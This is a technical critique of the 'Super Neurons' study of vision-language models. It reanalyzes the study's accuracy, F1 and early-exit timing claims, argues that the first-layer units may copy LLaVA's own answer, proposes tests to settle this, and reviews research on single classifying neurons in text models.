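The result for the occlusion questions is less clear. LLaVA scored 53.9% on the probing set, with an F1 of 46.1. The best accuracy for a single unit was 62.7%, and the best F1 was 69.0. Accuracy is the better evidence here than the 23-point gain in F1, because the probing set is balanced and answering "yes" to every question would give an F1 of 66.7. LLaVA's F1 was low mainly because it answered "yes" to only about a third of the questions. The best unit's accuracy is nearly 14 standard deviations above chance, so at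 least one unit carries some information about occlusion, though not much.

All the held-out scores are for groups of units. A group can contain coordinates from several layers, so these scores don't show how well the best coordinate would do alone on new questions.

### Groups of units on held-out questions

On held-out POPE questions, LLaVA scored 89.8% and its units scored 90.9%, whether they were averaged or voted. For the other benchmarks it helps to know what a trivial strategy would score, which depends on the base rate. We can recover the base rate $p$ from a published accuracy, precision $P$ and recall $R$. The wrong answers consist of missed "yes" questions, a share $p(1-R)$ of the total, and false "yes" answers, a share $pR(1/P - 1)$. Adding them and solving for $p$ gives

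$$p = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy}}{1 - 2R + R/P}$$

The next table gives F1 scores for majority votes on held-out questions. The scores in the column for always answering "yes" are $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of questions whose correct answer is "yes".

| Benchmark | Base rate | Always "yes" | LLaVA | LLaVA's units | Qwen | Qwen's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 52% | 68.0 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 93.7 |
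| InstaOrder, depth | 58% | 73.4 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| InstaOrder, occlusion | 15% | 25.8 | 25.3 | 33.2 | 5.1 | 33.0 |
| VizWiz | 50% | 66.7 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 82.1 | 80.2 |
| CLEVR | 50% | 66.7 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 85.6 | 88.7 |
| A-OKVQA | 25% | 40.0 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| ScienceQA | 33% | 49.2 | 54.7 | 54.6 | 73.1 | 73.2 |

The vote has a higher F1 than the model in 11 of the 14 comparisons, though by a point or less in five of those. Averaging instead of voting raises some scores and lowers others, by four points at most.

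None of the F1 scores for depth is higher than the score for always answering "yes". The units and the models do carry some information about depth (LLaVA's units get 65.2% right, against 57.9% for always answering "yes"), but F1 is a poor measure of it. On CLEVR, LLaVA and its units are both close to guessing, at 51.3% and 51.4% accuracy.

The largest gain in the table is Qwen's on occlusion. Musacchio and colleagues noticed that Qwen answered "no" almost every time, which gives a very low F1. But "no" is correct for 85% of these questions, so Qwen's accuracy was about 85%, while the precision and recall of its units imply an accuracy of about 77%. LLaVA's units scored 78.2% by majority vote, which is better than LLaVA's own 64.9% but worse than always answering "no". Someone who needs to detect occlusions might still prefer the units, because a system that always answers "no" detects none.

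The biggest gain in accuracy is on A-OKVQA, where LLaVA's score rises by 17.2 points to 72.0%. Only 25% of the options are correct, so always answering "no" would score 75%. LLaVA's F1 and accuracy imply that it answered "yes" to about 67% of the options. The vote answered "yes" to about 29%, which removed many false "yes" answers, but it accepted only 52% of the correct options, compared with LLaVA's 94%.

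### A better signal or a better threshold

The A-OKVQA result raises the possibility that the units know no more than the model and simply answer "yes" at a more sensible rate. To check this, we can estimate d′, the separation between "yes" and "no" questions, for the model's own answers as well as for the units'. Suppose that each set of answers comes from comparing some normally distributed quantity with a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the recall $R$ and the false-positive rate $f$ together, but leaves

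$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(R) - \Phi^{-1}(f), \qquad f = \frac{p}{1-p}\,R\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

unchanged. The table below applies this to published scores for majority votes. It includes Qwen3-VL-32b, one of two larger models that Musacchio and colleagues tried.

| Benchmark | Model | d′ of the model's answers | d′ of the units' vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | LLaVA-v1.5-7b | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| POPE | Qwen3-VL-4b | 3.2 | 3.2 |
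| CLEVR | Qwen3-VL-4b | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| VizWiz | Qwen3-VL-4b | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| ScienceQA | Qwen3-VL-4b | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| ScienceQA | Qwen3-VL-32b | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| A-OKVQA | LLaVA-v1.5-7b | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Depth | LLaVA-v1.5-7b | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Occlusion | LLaVA-v1.5-7b | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In most rows the two values are nearly the same. On CLEVR, Qwen's precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 84%, while those of its units imply 88%. But with a d′ of 2.4, Qwen's own answers would also reach 88% with the best threshold. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA's vote gained 17 points of accuracy even though it separated right from wrong options less well than LLaVA itself did.

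These comparisons favour the units, because the search uses 3,000 labelled questions while the model is given none. A fairer baseline, which also needs no training, would be the difference between the model's own "Yes" and "No" logits, with a threshold fitted to the same 3,000 questions. Musacchio and colleagues compared the units with few-shot prompting, attention heads and fine-tuning, but didn't report this baseline.

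LLaVA on occlusion is a real exception. Its units separate the classes much better than its answers do, though a signal of 0.7 is still weak. The normal model is rough, especially for rates close to 0% or 100%, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in the table may mean nothing.

It is still surprising that a vote among a few units can separate "yes" from "no" as well as the whole model. But the units do well mostly where the model does well. On CLEVR, LLaVA and its units both fail, while Qwen and its units both do well. This pattern wouldn't be expected if the units held a lot of knowledge that the model was failing to use.

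Results for the larger models are similar. Qwen3-VL-32b scored 81.4% on ScienceQA, and averaging its units gave 84.9%. LLaVA-v1.5-13b scored 88.7% on POPE, while averaging its units gave 88.8% and taking a vote among them gave 87.6%. The method still works at that size, although it gave LLaVA no meaningful improvement.

### How often the units agree with LLaVA

Musacchio and colleagues also measured how often the units' answers agreed with LLaVA's. For each of a series of accuracy cut-offs on the POPE probing set, they averaged the agreement rates of all the units above the cut-off. Agreement rose roughly logarithmically until the units were as accurate as LLaVA, then dropped sharply.

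Their explanation is that a unit that always agrees with the model can only match its accuracy, so a unit has to disagree with the model sometimes to do better.

This is correct, but the amount of disagreement it requires is small. When two classifiers give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one is right. If they differ on a share $D$ of the questions and the unit is right in a share $q$ of those cases, then

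$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{unit}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{model}} = D(2q - 1)$$

The best POPE unit beat the model by 1.8 points, so $D$ could have been as low as 1.8% if the unit was right every time the two disagreed. They would then agree on 98.2% of the questions. If they made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 84.6%. Agreement close to 84.6% would mean that the best units fail on different questions from the model, while agreement of about 98% would mean that they copy the model's answer almost everywhere and fix a few of its mistakes.

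Agreement with the model would rise with a unit's accuracy even if the unit's mistakes were unrelated to the model's. Because the model is right 90.7% of the time, agreement would climb from 66% to 83% as the unit's accuracy went from 70% to 90%. So the rising part of the curve isn't evidence that the units follow the model.

Luck could also produce some of the drop. If a unit is no better than LLaVA and answers differently on only 30 of 3,000 questions, it can lead by at most one point, even if it happens to be right on all 30. If such a unit differs on 300 questions, its lead has a standard deviation of 17 questions, or about 0.6 points, and the luckiest of many such units would lead by a point or two. A high cut-off therefore favours units that often differ from LLaVA, whether or not they are better. Testing those units on held-out questions would show whether they are still more accurate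 than LLaVA where their answers differ.

The same reasoning applies to the held-out POPE gain. On about 2,900 questions, a lead of 1.1 points means the group answered about 32 more correctly than the model did. If the two gave different answers on 5% of the questions, the lead would be 2.7 standard deviations from zero; if they differed on 15%, it would be 1.5. The gain is probably real, but it is too small to support a strong conclusion by itself.

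### Whether the units need the picture and the question

If the selected units detect objects, they should also work on photographs from other collections. Musacchio and colleagues tested this with POPE-style questions built from VOC. On these questions, units chosen on COCO photographs scored 91.6%, LLaVA scored 91.8%, and units chosen on VOC itself scored 91.9%. The COCO units transferred well, but they no longer outperformed the model.

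Shuffling the questions among the COCO images lowered accuracy to between 60% and 62%, about as much as shuffling the images had. Musacchio and colleagues take both results as a sign that the units do not rely on shortcuts in the questions or images.

The ten points above chance could come from the wording of the questions, or from the units detecting common objects that appear in both the original photograph and its replacement. The base rate implied by the scores stays at 52% after shuffling, which suggests that the old answers remained attached to the questions. With averaging, the units answered "yes" to 39% of the questions whose original answer was "yes" and to 17% of the rest. A perfect object detector would show the same kind of gap, because common objects, such as people, are more likely to be in both photographs. Rescoring with the correct answer for each new pair would distinguish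 the two explanations. LLaVA's own score on the shuffled pairs would also help, but the paper doesn't report one.

A test on the occlusion questions is less favourable to the units. Musacchio and colleagues replaced the word "obstructing" with "hiding", "occluding", or a random string of 3 to 10 characters. LLaVA was very sensitive to the wording. With "hiding", its accuracy fell from 64.9% to 16.2% because it answered "yes" to about 96% of the questions. The units' performance hardly changed. Their precision and recall imply an F1 of about 33 with either synonym and 31 with random strings, compared with 33.2 for the original word.

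Musacchio and colleagues conclude that the units are robust to wording and hold general knowledge about the task. But a question with a meaningless verb has no correct answer. If the units still match the occlusion labels almost as well, they can't be relying on the relation the question asks about. They may respond to something that often accompanies occlusion, such as the two objects' relative size or their distance apart. This holds whether the researchers kept the same units or searched again for each wording. So good scores on one type of question don't show that a unit is answering it.

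### Other uses for the same labels

For the 40-example comparison with Mitra and colleagues' attention heads, Musacchio and colleagues changed the VizWiz test to balanced yes/no questions, because about 77% of the original examples were "unanswerable" and the heads favoured that label.

The units were more accurate than the heads, but both methods were strongly biased toward "yes". The heads gave that answer to about 94% of the questions and the units to about 75%. The F1 scores were 66.1 for the heads and 68.1 for the units, close to the 66.7 for always answering "yes". LLaVA's own answers scored 72.9, so with so few examples neither method improved on asking the model.

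Fine-tuning compares better with the units when more labels are available. With 3,000 examples, updating all of LLaVA's weights produced a model that answered "yes" to every InstaOrder question. LoRA with 3,000 examples did no better than the units on occlusion (an F1 of 33.3 against 34.0 for averaged units) and worse on depth (66.5 against 72.9). LoRA's scores rose to 54.8 on occlusion and 76.4 on depth with 10,000 examples, and to 60.7 and 82.7 with 100,000.

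These results suggest that LLaVA can learn far more about occlusion than any small group of its existing coordinates reveals. The main advantage of using the units is that it leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps its other abilities. Musacchio and colleagues list the units' training time as zero minutes, compared with five for LoRA with 10,000 examples, but recording the activations takes about four minutes on eight GPUs.

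Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, was not competitive. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE fell from 89.8% with no examples to 60.8% with five.

### Down to layer 1

Musacchio and colleagues found accurate units throughout LLaVA, including in the shallowest layers. Few beat the model on POPE, but many more did on harder benchmarks, and many of those were in early layers. Occlusion and CLEVR shared more units than any other pair of benchmarks, and one coordinate beat LLaVA on four benchmarks. The researchers suggest that such units might be part of a shared decision process.

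When LLaVA's accuracy is close to chance, many units can beat it by luck. If it scored 51.3% on the CLEVR probing questions, as it did on the held-out ones, about 10,000 of 131,072 units guessing at random would beat it, and they would appear in every layer, including the early ones. One in thirteen of the occlusion units would also beat LLaVA on CLEVR by luck. Musacchio and colleagues cite LLaVA's poor results on both benchmarks and the similarity of the questions as reasons for the overlap. POPE is much better evidence for claims about depth in the network, because a unit needs over 90% accuracy there to match the model.

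Musacchio and colleagues also compared reading the first token of the generated answer with reading the last, and got 90.9% on POPE with either. The first token had a slightly higher F1 (91.2 against 91.0) and let the model stop generating much sooner. However, the combining rule may have changed along with the token, because all four scores for the last token match those listed elsewhere for averaging, and all four for the first token match those for majority voting.

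How early the model can stop depends on the cut-off for choosing units, because a lower cut-off admits weaker units, some of which are in earlier layers. The next table gives the results for held-out POPE questions at the first generated token.

| Cut-off on the probing set | Combined by | Exit layer | Accuracy | F1 | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 32 | 89.8% | 90.2 | 0.78 |
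| 92% | Vote | 15 | 90.9% | 91.2 | 0.16 |
| 91% | Average | 12 | 90.6% | 90.8 | 0.16 |
| 90% | Vote | 1 | 89.8% | 90.2 | 0.15 |

Only the last row is for an early layer, if "early" means the first quarter of the stack. Layers 12 and 15 are 38% and 47% of the way up, and all of the improvement over the full model comes from exits at those layers. At layer 1, accuracy and F1 both equal the full model's to a tenth of a point.

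Exiting at layer 1 gives the paper's headline speed-up of 5.10 times. But exiting at layer 15 is already 4.81 times faster than running the full model, so skipping another 14 layers saves only about a hundredth of a second. Most of the speed-up comes from not generating the rest of the answer. In these runs LLaVA could produce up to 128 tokens, far more than a "yes" or "no" requires.

A more detailed measurement on a faster GPU separates the two effects. LLaVA took 1.01 seconds with a limit of 128 tokens and 0.223 seconds with a limit of one. The first-layer units took 0.119 seconds, 1.9 times faster than the one-token version. Part of that gain came from skipping the software's usual output processing.

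The timings are odd for a method that stops after one layer. Prefill took 0.085 seconds with the first-layer units and 0.086 seconds in the one-token version of the full model, but stopping after layer 1 of 32 during prefill should have cut it to a small fraction of its usual time. Decode time did fall, from 0.024 seconds to 0.002, as one would expect if the units were read at layer 1 of the decode step, after the full model had already produced its first answer token.

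## What information the first layer can hold

The timings of the first-layer exit suggest that LLaVA may already have produced its answer before the units were used. That would change what the result means, because layer 1 has to match a word in the question to an object in the picture at the last prompt position, whereas one position later the input already contains the answer.

### A query that never changes

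LLaVA's prompt always ends with "ASSISTANT:", so the vector at the last prompt position, $x_n^0$, is the same for every question before the first layer runs. Any difference between questions in a first-layer unit at that position must come through attention.

An attention head compares a "query", computed from the vector at the current position, with a "key" from every position up to that one. Leaving out some rescaling, one head in layer 1 computes

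$$q = x_n^0 W_Q, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot (x_j^0 W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_n = \frac{\sum_{j \le n} w_j \, x_j^0 W_V W_O}{\sum_{j \le n} w_j}$$

where the $W$s are learned matrices, $d$ is the length of the query, and $o_n$ is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Since $x_n^0$ never changes, neither does $q$. The weight $w_j$ then depends only on token $j$ itself and on its distance from the end of the prompt, because LLaVA also encodes distance in this comparison. A patch that shows a dog gets the same $w_j$ whether the question is about a dog or a bicycle, except that a longer question moves the patch slightly further away.

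The head may still give more weight to nouns than to words like "the", or to patches with objects in them than to patches of sky. But a question that mentions a dog can't make it give more weight to the dog patches.

A head at the position of the word "dog" can do that, since its query comes from the word itself. However, all positions compute layer 1 from the same starting vectors, so the last position can't use what the "dog" position has computed until layer 2. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes a longer route, in which early layers copy the question's content into the punctuation and template tokens after it, and the answer position can then read it from there. Layer 1 can't complete this route either, because it takes two attention steps and a single layer performs only one.

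### Matching a word to a picture

The sums in the formula can be split into a part from the image tokens and a part from the text:

$$o_n = \frac{N_{\text{image}} + N_{\text{text}}}{D_{\text{image}} + D_{\text{text}}}$$

The image terms depend almost only on the picture, and the text terms only on the question. This is a serious limitation for questions about whether an object is present.

Suppose there are two photographs, one of a dog and one of a bicycle, and two questions, "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a bicycle?". We want some entry of $o_n$ to be above a threshold for the two matching pairs and below it for the other two. Multiplying both sides by the denominator, which is always positive, turns this into a condition of the form $f(\text{question}) + g(\text{picture}) > 0$. The matching pairs require

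$$f(\text{dog}) + g(\text{dog photo}) > 0, \qquad f(\text{bicycle}) + g(\text{bicycle photo}) > 0$$

and the mismatched pairs require

$$f(\text{dog}) + g(\text{bicycle photo}) \le 0, \qquad f(\text{bicycle}) + g(\text{dog photo}) \le 0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives a positive total, and adding the last two gives a total that isn't positive. But both totals contain the same four terms, so the conditions contradict each other, and one head can get at most three of the four pairs right.

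LLaVA has 32 heads in its first layer, each with its own softmax denominator, and the sum of their outputs can contain some interaction between the question and the picture. For example, a head that gives a lot of weight to the word "dog" has less left for the image. That changes how strongly the picture counts overall, but not which parts of it count.

The MLP that follows is much better suited to the job because a gated neuron multiplies two values computed from the same vector. Suppose a neuron's gate receives 4 when the question names a dog and −4 when it doesn't, and its other input is 1 when the picture contains a dog and −1 when it doesn't. Since SiLU(4) is about 3.9 and SiLU(−4) is about −0.07, the neuron's value is about 3.9 for a dog question with a dog in the picture and −3.9 for a dog question without one. For questions about other objects, it stays within 0.1 of zero. If each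 object had such a neuron and they all wrote to the same residual coordinate, that coordinate would be a general "yes" unit by the end of layer 1.

A first-layer unit at the last prompt position could in principle answer these questions, because the vision encoder has already done most of the recognition and the MLP can do the matching. The step most likely to fail is the attention pooling between them. LLaVA-1.5 passes 576 image tokens to the language model. If a dog covers 12 of them and an attention head weights all 576 equally, the dog makes up 2% of the average. The encoder may have spread information about the dog to other patches, which would help. Even so, a single coordinate needs a d′ of about 2.6 to reach 90% accuracy, and it would need this for every object in the benchmark.

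Probing results give some idea of how much information the last position holds in the early layers. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, trained linear probes on every layer of three vision-language models, using yes/no questions such as "Is the background black?". They compared probes on the averaged image tokens, the averaged question tokens and the last token. The last token gave the highest accuracy on many tasks, but the question tokens often did better in the early layers.

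The image tokens stayed near 50% on most tasks. They come before the question, so they can't reflect what the user asked, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) also points out. Kawasaki and colleagues add that averaging may have diluted local details.

The advantage of the question tokens is consistent with the model combining word and picture there first, but some of it may come from the wording of the questions. In one task, the "no" questions used words that another model had misread, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian". A probe could learn to answer "no" to misspelt words without using the picture.

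### Tracing the picture with interventions

Probes can't show which route the model relies on. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Yadav and colleagues tested this by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens. They set the score for each blocked connection to $-\infty$ before normalising the head's weights, which makes that connection's weight zero. If the probability of the correct answer then falls, the model was using the blocked connections.

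The experiments used six types of question about photographs, roughly 920 of each, and included only those that the model answered correctly. Most of the published results are for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers. Results were similar for three other LLaVA models, including the 7b version. Each experiment blocked nine layers, centered on a chosen layer.

- When the question tokens couldn't attend to the image, the answer's probability fell by about 60% on average for windows centred on the first five layers. There was a second, smaller drop around layer 10, of about 21% for four of the question types.
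- When the last position couldn't attend to the question, the main drop came in the middle layers. It reached about 30% for questions such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?".
- When the last position couldn't attend to the image directly, most question types showed no significant change.
- When the last position couldn't attend to itself, almost nothing changed, as one would expect of a template token.

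Zhang and colleagues then separated the image patches that contained the relevant objects from the other patches. The first drop came mostly from blocking the other patches, and the second from blocking the relevant ones. They interpret this to mean that the question tokens first receive general information about the scene, then details of the relevant objects, and that the result is passed to the last position in the middle layers.

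They also applied the unembedding matrix to the last position after every layer, as if the model had stopped there. The probability of the correct answer stayed near zero until around the middle layers, then rose sharply to between 20% and 70%.

The windows are too wide to isolate layer 1. A window centred on the first layer covers five layers, and one centred on the fifth covers nine. But if the answer had reached the last position in layer 1 and the model relied on it, blocking that position's access to the question in the early layers should have done more damage than blocking it in the middle layers.

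*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, a later study, describes a more complicated route but does not place it any earlier. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated their key experiments on other models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B are the two main models in the Super Neurons experiments.

Instead of blocking attention, they ran the model on two pictures with the same question. At one layer, they replaced the vectors at chosen positions in the first run with those from the second. They then measured how far the answer moved towards the one for the second picture:

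$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P(\text{second answer after replacement}) - P(\text{second answer before})}{P(\text{second answer in the second run}) - P(\text{second answer before})}$$

When the task was to name an object, replacing the image tokens had a large effect throughout the network, while replacing the question tokens had no effect at any layer. The last position must therefore get the object's identity directly from the image tokens in later layers. If it had already received that information in layer 1, replacing the image tokens afterwards would have changed nothing.

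Information about spatial relations instead moved into the question tokens in the intermediate layers, after which replacing the image tokens no longer affected the answers. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the question tokens at all layers in tests on natural photographs, 97% of the object answers still followed the original image tokens, while 91% of the spatial answers followed the replacement text.

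Part of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues may come from the prompts. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted Qwen towards the route through the text, even for naming objects, and three of Zhang's six question types list options. Salazar and colleagues also found that blocking the direct route can make the model fall back on the text, so it still answers correctly without a connection it normally uses. Blocking experiments can therefore make a route look less important than it is.

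*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports the earlier timing for LLaVA. Blocking all later tokens from attending to an object's patches hurt performance when applied in the early to middle layers, but hardly at all when applied after them. This is hard to reconcile with the model reading the image directly in late layers, unless patches outside the object also carry its identity.

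*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a similar shift with depth in a smaller Qwen model. It measures the advantage of transplanting vectors from a matching "donor" run over a control. At the first block tested, this advantage was 0.960 when the transplant covered the image positions, but it was not positive when the transplant covered the text positions. By block 24 the two advantages were almost equal, at 0.374 and 0.364.

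None of these experiments used the POPE questions, and they all measure what information a model *uses*. A first-layer coordinate could hold a readable answer that no later layer uses. But that would require layer 1 to match words to pictures at a position where the model apparently doesn't need the result until much later.

### After the model has said "Yes"

At the first decode step of a yes/no question, the input is nearly always one of two fixed vectors, one for "Yes" and one for "No". If a coordinate is positive in the "Yes" vector and negative in the "No" vector, its sign already gives the model's answer.

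Such coordinates should be common. If the signs in the two vectors were random and independent, about a quarter of LLaVA's 4,096 coordinates, or roughly a thousand, would qualify. The true number is probably lower, since related words tend to have similar vectors and layer 1 adds terms that may blur the difference. But a few dozen would be enough, and they would not depend on any information about the picture.

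Zhou's emotion experiment is an example of copying. The layer-0 probe's score at the first answer token corresponds to 185 correct answers on the 280 test images, compared with 184 for the model.

Zhou used the last prompt token for all the main analyses because it is identical for every image and comes before any answer. Zhou probed the answer token only as a diagnostic, and warns that a probe there "reads the model's own output instead of its internal representation".

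The warning applies to claims about early layers, but the chance-level score at the last prompt token doesn't show how much information that token holds after layer 1 has run. The probe's input there is constant, so a probe would score at chance for any model and any task.

### Which position did the Super Neurons come from?

Musacchio and colleagues say their units come from "the first generated token", which could mean either position. The following is inferred from their published numbers. Nobody has shown that the experiment read the answer token, and apparently nobody has checked.

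The first reason to suspect copying is that the first-layer units matched LLaVA's accuracy and F1 on POPE to a tenth of a point. With about 2,900 questions, matching accuracy means that the numbers of correct answers differ by at most about three, and matching F1 then limits recall to a range of about one point. If the units' accuracy could have fallen anywhere in a two-point range and their recall anywhere in a five-point range, both would match by chance about one time in a hundred. A match was more likely than that, because the researchers looked for a cut-off that preserved the model's performance.

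The cut-offs are stronger evidence of copying. A perfect copy of LLaVA's answer would match LLaVA's own score on the probing set, 90.7%, so a cut-off of 91% or 92% would exclude it and a cut-off of 90% would let it in. Lowering the cut-off from 91% to 90% moved the exit from layer 12 to layer 1. If accuracy built up gradually with depth, the exit should have moved only to perhaps layer 10, whereas copying predicts a sudden drop between these two cut-offs. Copying also explains the exact match, since a majority vote among copies gives the model's own answers.

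The agreement curve also fits, since many copies at exactly LLaVA's accuracy would make it drop sharply beyond that point. This is weaker evidence about layer 1, because units in late layers can hold a finished answer at either position.

The timings also suggest that the units were read during the decode step, since a full prefill seems to have run first. But the timing table also lists 0.024 seconds of decoding for ordinary generation with a limit of one token, which needs no decode step because prefill already produces that token. The profiler may have counted the last prompt token's pass as decoding. In that case, the units could have come from the last prompt position, after an unnecessary full prefill of the tokens before it.

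The written descriptions don't settle where the exit happens. In an online summary, the researchers place it "during the first autoregressive step", which most naturally means the first decode step but could also mean the pass that produces the first token. The paper says the method skips the autoregressive process completely, which favours the last prompt position.

The paper's equations also support this reading. They define the activations as the result of running the language model on the image and the text prompt, with no answer token in the input. However, they don't specify which position the activations come from. The model's input also has one more position than the image and text tokens combined, and the paper doesn't explain the extra one. It could be a start-of-sequence marker or a generated token.

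The best evidence against pure copying comes from the harder benchmarks, where units in shallow layers are more accurate than the model, which a copy of its answers could not be. Luck could explain this on CLEVR, where LLaVA's own accuracy is close to chance. But on VizWiz, LLaVA scored 64.8% on the probing set and luck alone would reach only about 57%, so some shallow units must hold something other than a copy.

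A first-layer unit could hold information about the correct answer without matching the question to the picture. The wording of a VizWiz question may make one answer more likely, and a first-layer unit can pool words at either position. At the answer token, it could combine the wording with a copy of the model's answer. LLaVA said "yes" to about 77% of the held-out VizWiz questions, but "yes" was correct for only half, so a unit that changed some of the doubtful "yes" answers to "no" would do better than the model.

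A-OKVQA gives mixed evidence on whether the selected units copy the model's answer. For both models, the cut-off on this dataset was below the model's own probing accuracy, so units that copied its answer would have qualified. With Qwen, the vote matched the model's accuracy, precision and recall to a tenth of a point. With LLaVA, the vote differed greatly from the model and rejected many correct options that LLaVA had accepted. If many of the selected units had copied LLaVA's answer, those units should have dominated the vote.

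Copying seems the more likely explanation for the first-layer result on POPE, mainly because of the sudden drop in the exit layer and the intervention results for the last position. It would also remove the practical benefit, because prefill has already produced the "Yes" or "No" by the time the decode step begins, and reading that token directly would be faster than running another layer.

If all the units came from the answer token, the same doubt would apply to those in layers 12 and 15, because they also had LLaVA's answer as an input. Their small advantage on POPE would then come from correcting a finished answer rather than reaching one early.

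### How to settle it

The decisive test would keep LLaVA's vision encoder, connector, token vectors and first layer, remove the other 31 layers, and read the activations at the last prompt position. The truncated model would process the 3,000 probing questions, and the search for units would run as before, followed by a test on held-out questions. Because the truncated model never produces an answer, no answer could leak into the activations.

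If the best units still scored about 90%, the first layer would hold the answer. A score near 60% would suggest that they reflected only wording and common objects, since the original units scored about the same with shuffled pictures. Running the same search before layer 1 would check for mistakes in the position or layer number. The input there is constant, so every coordinate must score exactly 50% on a balanced set if both are correct.

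A second test would use the full model but override its answer. It would feed in "No" after each prompt, whatever LLaVA had answered, and read the first-layer units at that token. Units that only copy the answer would then indicate "no" for every prompt.

The easiest check is to compare the first-layer vote with LLaVA's answer on each of the roughly 2,900 held-out questions, which requires only the existing outputs. If LLaVA's answer is copied from the vote, the two should agree on nearly all of the questions. If they were equally accurate but made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 82%.

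## Single units that classify in text-only models

Researchers have known since at least 2017 that one number inside a language model can classify text nearly as well as the whole model. Studies of text-only models cover more kinds of unit than the Super Neurons experiments and roughly indicate how deep in a network such units usually are. Some also include controls that the Super Neurons experiments lack, such as a search through a network with random weights.

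### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte (roughly one character). It had a single layer of 4,096 units, whose values changed after each byte it read.

They then ran the network on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They recorded the values of all 4,096 units after the last byte of each review and fitted a linear probe to them, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. Using the probe's weights, they identified one unit that tracked sentiment. With a fitted threshold, that unit alone classified 92.30% of the 25,000 test reviews correctly. The probe on all the units reached 92.88%, or about 145 more reviews.

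LLaVA's best POPE unit had a similar score, but the tasks are very different. Radford and colleagues list, for comparison, a classifier based on words and short phrases that gets 91.87% on the same film reviews. A long review contains many clues to a single verdict, and a unit can add them up as the model processes the text.

When Radford and colleagues held the unit's value at 1, the network wrote positive reviews, and at −1 it wrote mostly negative ones. This is evidence that the unit played a causal role in writing reviews, and most later studies of single units don't provide such evidence.

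The sentiment neuron is not a precedent for an early-layer neuron carrying a model's answer, though. Its network has only one layer, but that layer runs a thousand times on a thousand-byte review before the neuron's value is read.

### How many neurons grammar needs

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied grammar in four models, including BERT, and found nothing so concentrated. They used "neuron" to mean one entry of a layer's output, which in a transformer is a residual coordinate. BERT has 9,984 of these per token, counting the input vectors as a layer.

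The researchers trained a linear probe on all the coordinates, ranked them by the size of their weights, and retrained the probe on the top-ranked ones, adding more until its accuracy came within half a percentage point of the original's. For parts of speech, the probe needed about 400 of BERT's coordinates to reach 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% using all of them. For "supertags", which describe how a word combines with the phrases around it, it needed about 1,500.

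One threshold can't choose among dozens of tags, so a task like this would need several units no matter how the model stored the information. But syntax was also spread more evenly across BERT's coordinates than word class was. Durrani and colleagues compared keeping only the top-ranked fifth of the coordinates with keeping a random fifth, without retraining the probe. Accuracy on parts of speech was 90.2% with the top fifth and 28.5% with the random fifth. Accuracy on supertags was 75.1% and 71.1%, so the ranking made little difference for that task.

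### Skill neurons

*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen et al., 2022) reported single MLP neurons that did as well as a whole model on several tasks. The model was RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT with about 37,000 MLP neurons.

Their method starts with prompt tuning. They placed 127 extra vectors in front of each text and trained only those vectors, not the model's weights, until the model filled in a blank with the right label, such as "Positive" or "Negative". RoBERTa has no causal mask, so these positions can receive information from the text after them.

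They then measured every neuron's activation at each of the 127 positions. Each neuron's threshold was its average activation on the training examples, and either side of the threshold could count as "positive". A neuron's score was its accuracy at its best position, averaged over five rounds of prompt tuning.

The table shows results for three two-way tasks and one three-way task. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. TweetEval has three classes (positive, negative and neutral), so Wang and colleagues combined the best neurons for two yes/no subtasks.

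| Task | Best neuron, random network | Best neuron, random prompt | Best neuron, tuned prompt | Full model, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.8% | 78.1% | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| IMDB | 58.0% | 76.7% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| QNLI | 54.3% | 69.5% | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| TweetEval (three classes) | 48.3% | 48.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |

The QNLI result is the most relevant to LLaVA because both involve relating a question to something else in the input. A single neuron in the pretrained model reached 86.0% accuracy, while the best neuron in a random network was only a few points above chance. Pretraining therefore accounted for most of the accuracy above chance on the two-way tasks, but it made no difference on tweets until the prompt was tuned.

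Tuning the prompt added 13 to 17 points on the two-way tasks. The tuning used tens of thousands of labelled examples for some of these tasks and aimed to make the full model produce the right label, so a neuron read afterwards may carry the result of a computation that the prompt set up. The neurons' small leads over the full model on IMDB and QNLI mean little, because the method, as defined, scores each neuron on the same questions it uses to rank them.

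Wang and colleagues also checked whether the neurons simply respond to certain words. They listed the words most and least associated with the top SST-2 neuron and concluded that the words don't convey sentiment. But the least associated words include "sham", "bogus", "repression" and "illegal", which look a lot like a sentiment signal.

Words alone probably don't explain the neuron's accuracy. The neuron scored 91.6% on SST-2, while the word-and-phrase classifier in Radford and colleagues' comparison scored 79.4% on a closely related set of film-review sentences.

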